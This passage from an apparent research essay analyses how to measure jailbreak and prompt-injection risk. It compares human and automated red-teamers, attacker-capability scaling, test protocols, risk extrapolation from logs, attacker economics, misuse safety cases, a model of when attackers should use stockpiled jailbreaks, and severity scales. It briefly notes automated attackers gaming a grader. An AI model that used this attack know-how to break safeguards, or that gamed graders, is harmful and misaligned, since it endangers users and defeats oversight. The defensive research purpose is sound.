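| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |

The first row compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two people who tried all 29. Nasr and colleagues expected several independent runs to do considerably better than one, because the search's success varied a lot from run to run.

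They give further reasons for caution in an appendix. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, and some people submit the same thing over and over, possibly with a script. Both lower the average human success rate without making the experts less dangerous. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. An attempt by a person takes far more effort than one by a machine, so the same number of attempts does not mean the same amount of effort.

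Two other projects give a rough idea of how much more human attacks cost than automated ones. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work by seven experts, who submitted 2,894 attacks, or about $7 for each. Human attackers had spent over 3,700 hours on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with only one full success. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had broken those classifiers with about 660,000 queries, which cost roughly $330. At those prices, one expert submission costs as much as about 14,000 automated queries.

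More queries don't necessarily bring new ideas, though. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search found, and the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Automated attackers can also produce false successes. Some in the study learned to get high scores from an automated grader without achieving anything a real attacker would want, so the researchers checked the successes by hand.

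An automated attacker also can't report that its target is set up unrealistically. In its default configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every reported attack in the study by Zhang and colleagues, often because it put off financial actions when instructions were unclear. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification. Human experts then broke the model, which had no added defence, in 97.6% of the 42 banking scenarios they tried, while one type of automated attacker succeeded 5.6% of the time on a similar set. Someone who knows how customers use the agent has to decide which configuration to test.

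Specially trained attackers have since narrowed the gap between software and people, and on some tasks reversed it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to write prompt injections by playing against models that were learning to resist them. OpenAI used about as much computation to train it as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The researchers tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human participants when it could make only one attack, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than they did. The 2025 finding that people outperform software is therefore probably out of date, at least for prompt injection.

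OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red alone could therefore overstate its robustness, so a fair test needs other attackers as well.

### Attackers that improve while the defence stays the same

An automated attacker does not get tired, but its operator can replace it with a better one. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of using better attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested over 600 pairings of 22 attacking models and 29 target models. Attackers used up to four published jailbreak methods, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method. They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

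Stronger models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target's score was higher than the attacker's. The researchers described this with the log-odds of each score, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The capability gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and for a typical target the success rate follows

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

If the two models have the same score, δ is zero and the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. Suppose a deployed target scores 80% on the exam and never changes. An attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 8% of requests, and later attackers that score 80% and 90% would succeed on about 31% and 65%. A developer who tested the target only once, with the first attacker, would have an estimate of 8%, which is too low for the later attackers.

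These figures come from extending the curve beyond the data, since the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%. The curve also doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. This training also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Developers can therefore build in some margin against future attackers, but doing so may make the model less useful to users.

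The researchers also predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. They treat a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%, and their formula gives that attacker a success rate of 11% against a target that scores 95%. This prediction is the least convincing part of the study, because a skilled person learns from one target to the next and can use the latest models as tools.

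Evidence from 2026 supports the trend only in part. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest of their 13 models to break. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) found that attacks on classification tasks succeeded more often against more accurate targets (a correlation of 0.62). The attacker's own accuracy correlated with success at 0.42, which was not statistically significant. That result implies only about 15 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Accuracy on one task is also not the same as general capability.

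*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three models using an automated attacker and 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful responses and the more capable Fable 5 gave 620, which fits the trend of more capable models giving fewer. But Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, almost as many as Opus 4.8, so the safeguards around a model can evidently matter more than its capability.

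Both the 2025 trend and its exceptions are reasons to test again. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to re-evaluate deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out, since anyone can download it and use it to attack. Developers should also rerun the old attacker. If the old attacker's success rate hasn't changed but the new one's is higher, the attackers have improved and the system has not become weaker.

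### Equal budgets and separate results

Averaging results across several attackers can be badly misleading, because an attacker who wants the result will use the best method they can find. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 jailbreaks against ten models. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average success rate was 9% and half the jailbreaks never worked, but the best one succeeded 82% of the time. On GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5% and the best was 94%.

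The next table shows an invented test in which each attacker has $5,000 to spend on the same 100 scenarios.

| Attacker | Attempts | Successful attempts | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known attacks | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| General-purpose model | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 4 |
| Model trained to attack | 39,300 | 96 | 0.24% | 16 |
| Human experts | 700 | 84 | 12% | 60 |
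| Pooled | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 20 on average |

A developer could truthfully report a 0.2% attack success rate per attempt, even though experts can break 60% of the scenarios with $5,000 worth of work. Averaging over attackers instead of attempts gives 20%, which is still only a third of the experts' rate. The developer could also easily manipulate this average, halving it to 10% by adding four more lists of old attacks that never work.

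A more useful measure is the number of scenarios that at least one attacker broke. In the invented test this would be between 60 and 80, depending on how much the attackers' successes overlapped. Zhang and colleagues reported such a count for their own defence, which shows an agent untrusted text as an image. With the defence on, no single type of attacker broke more than about 21% of the scenarios on GPT-5.4 mini, but all their attacks together broke 31%. The sets of scenarios differed slightly, and the 31% includes attacks first developed against other models. They also published results for each type of attacker and described its budget. The budgets were unequal, which partly explains the differences in results.

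A test that avoids these problems could run as follows.

1. Fix the version of the system, its settings and safeguards, and the definition of a break. Use the settings that customers use.
2. Include a fixed list of attacks as a baseline, a general-purpose model that revises its attacks, a model trained to attack, and paid experts. At least one attacker should have played no part in training the system. It is hard to know in advance which will do best. Fang and colleagues found that methods that learn from the target's replies beat methods that simply try many variations on GPT-4 (71.5% to 45.0%), but lost to them on GPT-5.1 (26.8% to 50.9%).
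3. Give each attacker the same amount of money, including labour, computing and preparation. Log attempts and hours too, for readers who care about a different measure of effort.
4. Tell the attackers how the defence works, and let them revise their attacks in response to it.
5. Decide before the test when each attacker will stop, for example when the money runs out. If an attacker breaks a scenario early, it should spend the rest of its budget on the others.
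6. Run each automated attacker several times from different starting points and report the spread.
7. Have people check the successes and a sample of the failures.
8. Report the scenarios each attacker had broken after, say, $50, $500 and $5,000, followed by the number that at least one attacker broke. Describe the instructions given to each attacker.

The stopping rule matters because a developer who can stop at any time can almost always get a good result. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being broken in each week of testing. If the developer plans three weeks and reports them all, the chance of a clean record is 34%. If the developer can publish the first clean week and ignore the others, the chance of getting one within three weeks is 97%. Testers who want to show that a defence is weak create the opposite problem when they keep going until something works and don't report how long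 it took.

### Whether real accounts would stop the attack

Developers can object that such tests exaggerate the danger, because real users face limits on how much they can send, monitors look for suspicious patterns, and companies ban accounts that keep making harmful requests. This objection is reasonable for attacks that need a huge number of queries. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Its attack also took months to develop, and the $330 does not include that work.

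Many attacks need far fewer queries. The median for the search by Nasr and colleagues was at most 110, and in the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 most successes came within the first one or two revisions. Suppose the company bans an account after 20 attempts and a new one costs $5 (both figures are invented). An attack that takes 110 queries would need six accounts, at an extra cost of $30. One that takes 660,000 would need 33,000 accounts, at an extra cost of $165,000, and would be hard to hide. Bans would probably stop the longer attack but would barely affect the shorter one.

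Even this calculation assumes that all the queries go to the monitored product. An attacker can practise on an open model and send only the finished attack, although it may not work as well on the real target. With prompt injection, the agent that reads the attack is running on the victim's account, so banning the attacker's account would not stop an attack already on a web page or in an inbox. But that attacker often can't see how the agent responded, whereas the automated attackers in these tests usually could.

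Limits and bans are defences, so a developer can test them too. One group of attackers would get accounts exempt from both, while another would get ordinary accounts and pay for replacements out of the same budget. The staff who monitor the product would not know about the test. If the first group broke 40% of the scenarios and the second 10% (invented figures again), the developer should publish both numbers, because the 10% applies only while the monitoring works as well as it did during the test. The 40% is closer to the risk from an attacker who has learned to avoid the monitoring.

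## Estimating the risk from a motivated adversary

A test with paid experts or tireless software shows what those attackers achieved, and deployment logs show what was achieved by whoever happened to attack the system. A motivated adversary may resemble neither group, so estimating that adversary's chance of success requires a developer to extrapolate from one population of attackers to another. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the two populations overlap.

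### Reweighting the logs

Pollsters whose sample contains too few young people give extra weight to the young people they did reach. A developer can do the same with attackers. After sorting the people in the logs into classes by skill and effort, the developer calculates

P(break) = Σ *q*(*c*) · *s*(*c*)

Here *s*(*c*) is the share of people in class *c* who broke the system, and *q*(*c*) is the share of class *c* among the attackers the developer worries about. The developer can calculate *s*(*c*) from the logs but has to choose *q*(*c*) by judging the threat.

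The numbers in this example are invented. An AI assistant has 20,000 people try to break it in its first year, and 40 succeed, a field failure rate of 0.2% per person. The developer wants to know the chance that a skilled adversary would break it within 40 hours. Analysts who have not seen the outcomes classify 400 of the people as skilled, and those 400 made 17 of the 40 breaks. For simplicity, people give up only at the end of a period.

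| Hours of effort | Skilled people still trying | Broke the system in this period | Share who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 400 | 8 | 98% |
| 2 to 5 | 150 | 6 | 96% |
| 5 to 10 | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| After 10 | 0 | No data | No data |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives an 88.4% chance that the system is still unbroken after ten hours of skilled work. The chance of a break is therefore 11.6%, or 58 times the field failure rate. The estimate assumes that the people who gave up would have done about as well as those who continued.

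Reweighting works well for the first few hours. If the developer expects a criminal forum to send 100 skilled people who will each spend five hours, about six of them should succeed. The estimate for ten hours is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 21%, because the data for hours five to ten come from just 50 people, 0.25% of those in the logs, and include only three breaks.

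Reweighting can't estimate the chance that an adversary succeeds within 40 hours, because nobody in the logs tried for that long. But an adversary who would have succeeded within ten hours would also succeed within 40, so we can conclude from the logs only that the chance is between 12% and 100%, ignoring sampling error.

### The missing 30 hours

Any narrower range depends on an assumption about hours 10 to 40. In the logs, the hazard was roughly constant and averaged 0.0123 per hour.

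| Assumption about hours 10 to 40 | Hazard per hour | Chance of a break within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has failed for ten hours will never succeed | 0 | 12% |
| Attackers run out of known methods and the hazard falls by 90% | 0.0012 | 15% |
| The hazard stays the same | 0.0123 | 39% |
| Attackers learn the system and the hazard doubles | 0.0246 | 58% |
| Every attacker finds a way in | No limit | 100% |

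Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With a constant hazard, the interval of 6% to 21% at ten hours becomes 23% to 61% at 40 hours. The adversary's skill matters about as much as the shape of the tail. With a constant hazard, the 40-hour estimate is 77% if the adversary is three times as effective per hour as the skilled people in the logs, and 15% if the adversary is a third as effective.

The logs alone support a range of 12% to 100%, and the three intermediate assumptions give 15% to 58%. An average of the rows would have no evidence behind it, because nothing in the logs makes one row more likely than another.

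It would be better to collect data where the logs have none. Ten experts working 40 hours each at $60 an hour would cost $24,000. If three of them succeeded, the 95% interval would run from 7% to 65%, which would rule out only the last row. Forty experts would cost $96,000. If 12 of them succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 17% and 47%, and only the constant hazard would still fit. The result would apply to the adversary only if the experts were about as skilled.

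The number of adversaries also matters. If five try in a year and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91% with the constant hazard and 55% even if the hazard falls by 90%. If they all try the same ideas, the chance could be little higher than for a single adversary.

### Forecasting failures that a small test misses

For one kind of extrapolation, researchers have measured how large the errors are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked whether a test of a few hundred prompts can predict the worst failure among tens of thousands. A prompt that fails once might still succeed one time in a million, and they call this chance its elicitation probability. Larger collections of prompts contain worse outliers, and the increase is regular enough to extrapolate. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only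 one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

−ln *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 succeeds one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 should succeed about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no failures.

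Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts asking how to make dangerous substances was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time. The first method's average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more, although most of the probabilities were tiny. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, which sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

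This method predicts the results of using more prompts like those already tested. An AI model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from one instruction and did not revise them after a refusal. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study differences between test and deployment prompts, and that real adversaries may adapt. For the invented assistant, the method might forecast the results of ten times as many similar prompts, but it could not predict what would happen in the missing 30 hours, when an adversary would be learning from each failure.

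### The case for counting real attackers

Everything so far assumes that the adversary will attack. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users escape harm each year even though many neglect basic precautions. If criminals always exploited the weakest link, far more people would be victims. They argue that a large-scale attacker has to profit on average, not just when an attack works. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

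*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that even if two million criminals preyed on two billion internet users, there would be 1,000 users for each criminal, so most users could never face a persistent attacker. Finding profitable victims is also difficult. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to be profitable, the criminal has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Even a stolen bank password may bring in little, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers.

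Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about machine learning in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Much academic research studies attacks that use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change a model's output. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no such attack in a public database of AI incidents. They also examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which had been unsure about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data, and many of the tricks in a smaller sample were decades old.

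Later work supports this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and finds that in some, a real attacker would have gained nothing, and in others, academics attacked a live system without malice. For software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues to show that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

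If this is right, the 39% in the invented case could greatly overstate the danger, because a 39% chance of success causes no harm if every capable adversary has something more profitable to do. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. A developer with a limited budget could prevent more harm by blocking the attacks people use than by defending against the best attack imaginable.

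The evidence can miss successful attacks. The phishing sample contained pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

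They also criticised how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human work. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Judged by queries alone, the winners' attack was more efficient, but they may well have spent more time on it.

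### When one success is enough

Evaluators who look for the worst case reply that averages matter little if a single success would be a disaster. For example, if 10,000 fraudsters each had a 1% chance of stealing $1,000, the expected harm would be $100,000. A single attacker with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage would add $10 million. Herley accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings. His argument applies to people who attack for money, whereas a group that wants to kill people doesn't need to make a profit.

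Copying weakens the economic argument even for thieves. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who finds one flaw in a widely used product and robs one victim after another until somebody discovers the method. The flaw is worth

*E* = ((1 − *P*f) · *L* − *P*c · *F*) / *P*d

to the thief, where *L* is the value of the loot, *P*f is the chance that an attack fails, *P*c is the chance of conviction, *F* is the cost of the punishment, and *P*d is the chance that one use exposes the flaw and leads to a fix. With invented values of $1,000 for the loot, a 50% chance of failure, and a 0.1% chance of a punishment worth $100,000, each theft earns the thief $400 on average. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $40,000.

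A company that has only $1,000 to steal may therefore face a thief willing to spend up to $40,000, because the thief expects to steal from everyone else too. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that works for every user of a model. It also suggests that raising the chance of exposure is a cheap defence, since doubling it to 2% halves the flaw's value to $20,000, even if the flaw is no harder to find.

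AI can also lower the cost of developing attacks, which has protected most people. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the development cost. A hypothetical attack that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $20 per victim needs 2,500 victims to break even. If AI cuts the development cost to $2,000, the attack needs only 100, and software with few users becomes worth attacking.

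They also tested whether a language model could search emails for secrets, using half a million messages from about 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. The model found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional tool, and made fewer mistakes. Processing all the messages cost $60 to $100, or less than a dollar per employee. Herley had classed attacks that require research on each victim as unscalable because they take too much labour, but at these prices some of them can scale.

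Both approaches multiply the number of attackers by their chance of success and the harm, so the choice between them depends largely on which of these numbers the developer can check. For ordinary fraud, last year's losses are a good guide, and a wrong estimate will soon show up in this year's. Mass-casualty attacks have no such record, and the first sign that the estimate was too low might be the attack itself. A developer should probably use economic estimates for harms like fraud, and assume that at least one capable attacker will attempt a mass-casualty attack.

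### A safety case built on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause serious harm from those based on safeguards that control the harm it could do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which uses attackers' effort to estimate risk.

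The developer asks a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each member has obtained over time. Members who get caught keep their accounts, because a ban would leave them less time to attack. The developer adds to their recorded time the delay a ban would have caused, which a separate team measures by trying to get new accounts.

Clymer and colleagues then ask how this extra time would affect novices, whom they define as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day. Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, the novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success:

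*p*with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*without(*r*/*Q*)

The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage from a success, times the average of *p*(*t*) over how long novices are willing to keep trying. The risk the AI assistant adds is this total minus the risk that would exist without it.

In a hypothetical example, a project requires 100 requests, which take 20 days at five a day. Safeguards add 40 days, for a total of 60. Two novices a year attempt the project, and each has a 1% chance of success if they complete the requests. Half of novices would persist for 20 days, but only 5% would persist for 60. The safeguards therefore reduce the expected number of successes from one per century to one per thousand years.

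All of that improvement comes from people giving up. If the attackers were as willing to spend 60 days as 20, the safeguards would not reduce the risk at all. The safety case therefore depends on an estimate of how soon people lose interest, and the developer has to rely on expert judgement for it because there is little evidence on how long real attackers persist. The example also deliberately covers novices, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from a well-funded group of specialists.

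Boredom can affect the red team too. Clymer and colleagues warn that its members might stop looking for new attacks, and suggest paying a bonus for success and dropping contractors who do much worse than the others. These measures should keep the team's effort up, but changes in the team make trends harder to interpret, and the developer might drop someone pursuing a difficult idea that had not yet worked.

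The model assumes that attempts are independent, which would no longer be true if someone published a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices need time to use the answers. A developer who promises to respond within one month would be fast enough in that case, but far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

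They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, though a developer can choose cautious values. Its main advantage over a bare attack success rate is that critics can see which assumption to dispute. In the invented example, raising the share who persist for 60 days from 5% to 20% quadruples the risk, so more evidence about that share would help most.

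### Attackers who save their best jailbreak

None of these methods would detect a jailbreak that its owner has not used yet. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, gives a simple model of when an attacker benefits from waiting. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, and the jailbreak will be more valuable later, when models are more capable.

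Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life in months, so the chance that it still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/*h*). Let τ be the time in which model capabilities double. The essay's author assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using it now, is then

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Waiting slightly longer raises the value of a working jailbreak at a proportional rate of 1/(τ + Δ) and lowers its chance of working at a rate of (ln 2)/*h*. The best time to use it is when these are equal:

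Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The original calculation used METR's doubling time of 4.3 months for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR's estimate in November 2026 was 3.6 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and an assumed jailbreak half-life of 12 months, the best delay is about 13.7 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 45% chance of still working, but it would be worth 4.8 times as much, so its expected value has more than doubled. In this model, waiting increases the expected value whenever the half-life is longer than 2.5 months.

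The answer changes greatly with the assumptions. The table keeps the 3.6-month doubling time and, unless it says otherwise, the 12-month half-life.

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 13.7 months |
| The half-life is 3 months | 0.7 months |
| The half-life is 5 years | 83 months |
| The value stops growing after one doubling | 3.6 months |
| The value doubles whenever capabilities double | No limit |
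| The attacker also has a 50% chance every six months of losing the opportunity | 2.2 months |

The essay cites an estimate that the median time before somebody else discovers and discloses an unknown software flaw is five years. Nobody appears to have measured the equivalent for secret jailbreaks. The essay also acknowledges that the value could grow faster or slower than linearly, and this alone could change the best delay from a few months to forever.

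It is also doubtful that jailbreaks are patched at a steady rate. The number of working jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and then by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which had new classifiers. An attacker who had been saving a jailbreak for a model as capable as Fable 5 would probably have lost it just as it became valuable. Secret jailbreaks may last longer than those in a catalogue, but the risk of suddenly losing them still gives attackers a reason to use them sooner.

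It is also unclear how many attackers plan this carefully. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Some attackers need money now, and others don't need to hold a jailbreak back because they can use it sparingly. By Schechter and Smith's formula, a method with little chance of exposure per use can earn money for a long time. Waiting makes most sense for a jailbreak that the developer would fix after one use.

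If 10% of adversaries already had a working jailbreak for the invented assistant, the 39% estimate would rise to 45% and the 12% lower limit to 20%. Withheld attacks could affect trends more, because they would tend to appear together when a sufficiently capable model came out. A year with few attacks on an older model is therefore weak evidence about the next year.

### Attackers who switch to another model

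An adversary who cannot break one model can try another. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security therefore depends heavily on the weakest models within an attacker's reach. If several models would give equally useful help, the adversary only has to break the one that is cheapest to break. In FAR.AI's test, breaking that model cost less than 1/200 of the estimated cost of breaking the strongest. Some of the jailbreaks used building blocks that FAR.AI says a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

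When models differ in capability, the attacker should compare value as well as cost. Suppose, with invented values, that a weaker model's help is worth $5,000 to a criminal and costs $58 to unlock, while a stronger model's help is worth $20,000 and costs $14,000. The criminal should attack the stronger model, which yields a profit of $6,000 rather than $4,942. If the stronger model's help were worth only $18,000, the profit from it would fall to $4,000, so the criminal would choose the weaker model and the stronger model's developer would see no attack.

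A low number of attacks on a developer's model can mean that a rival model is easier to break. If the rival developer fixes its safeguards, attackers may come back, and the first model's field failure rate could rise even though the model hasn't changed. A developer should track how hard rival models are to break and treat a large change as a reason to revise its forecast.

Attackers' ability to switch models also complicates the safety case. If an attacker could get the same help from another model for $58, a break in the better-defended one adds little risk. That is a fair description of the risk today, but every developer could use the same argument to excuse its own weak safeguards by citing another developer's. The estimate should therefore include a second figure for the added risk if the other models were properly defended.

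### Scoring a single jailbreak

After someone finds a jailbreak, the developer must judge how much it changes the risk from everyone else. Anthropic designed its draft severity scale for this purpose, and Quartz reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on it. Two of its four factors, discoverability and ease of weaponization, concern the attacker's effort. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while a jailbreak gets zero if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Ease of weaponization covers only the work left once an attacker knows the technique.

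Finding a jailbreak should be scored separately from using it because publication removes only the work of finding it. In the invented case, the chance of success for anyone with a copy would rise from 39% to nearly 100% and stay there until the developer fixed the jailbreak. The discoverability score should therefore change on the day of publication, even though the model and the jailbreak have not changed.

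A low discoverability score can understate the risk from a motivated adversary. If a criminal group spends months finding a jailbreak and keeps it secret, almost nobody else can obtain it, but the group can still use it. The score reflects how many people are likely to have the jailbreak, not what its owner could do with it. Anthropic treats the combined score as a minimum and lets reviewers raise it, for instance when a fix will take a long time. Evidence that a capable group already has the technique should be another reason to raise it.

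The levels are also too coarse to replace an estimate of probability. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but assigns levels by adding up scores on the four factors. A jailbreak that is very useful but hard to find can therefore get the same level as one that is less useful but public. The public one is more likely to cause frequent small harms, while the hard-to-find one might matter only if a particular adversary has it.

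Other bodies are working on similar scales. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one in November 2026, modelled on the standard ratings for software flaws. The Forum's scale also considers how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Whichever scale a developer adopts, it should publish a dated score for each factor, so that readers worried about a patient expert can ignore discoverability and look at what the jailbreak would let that expert do.
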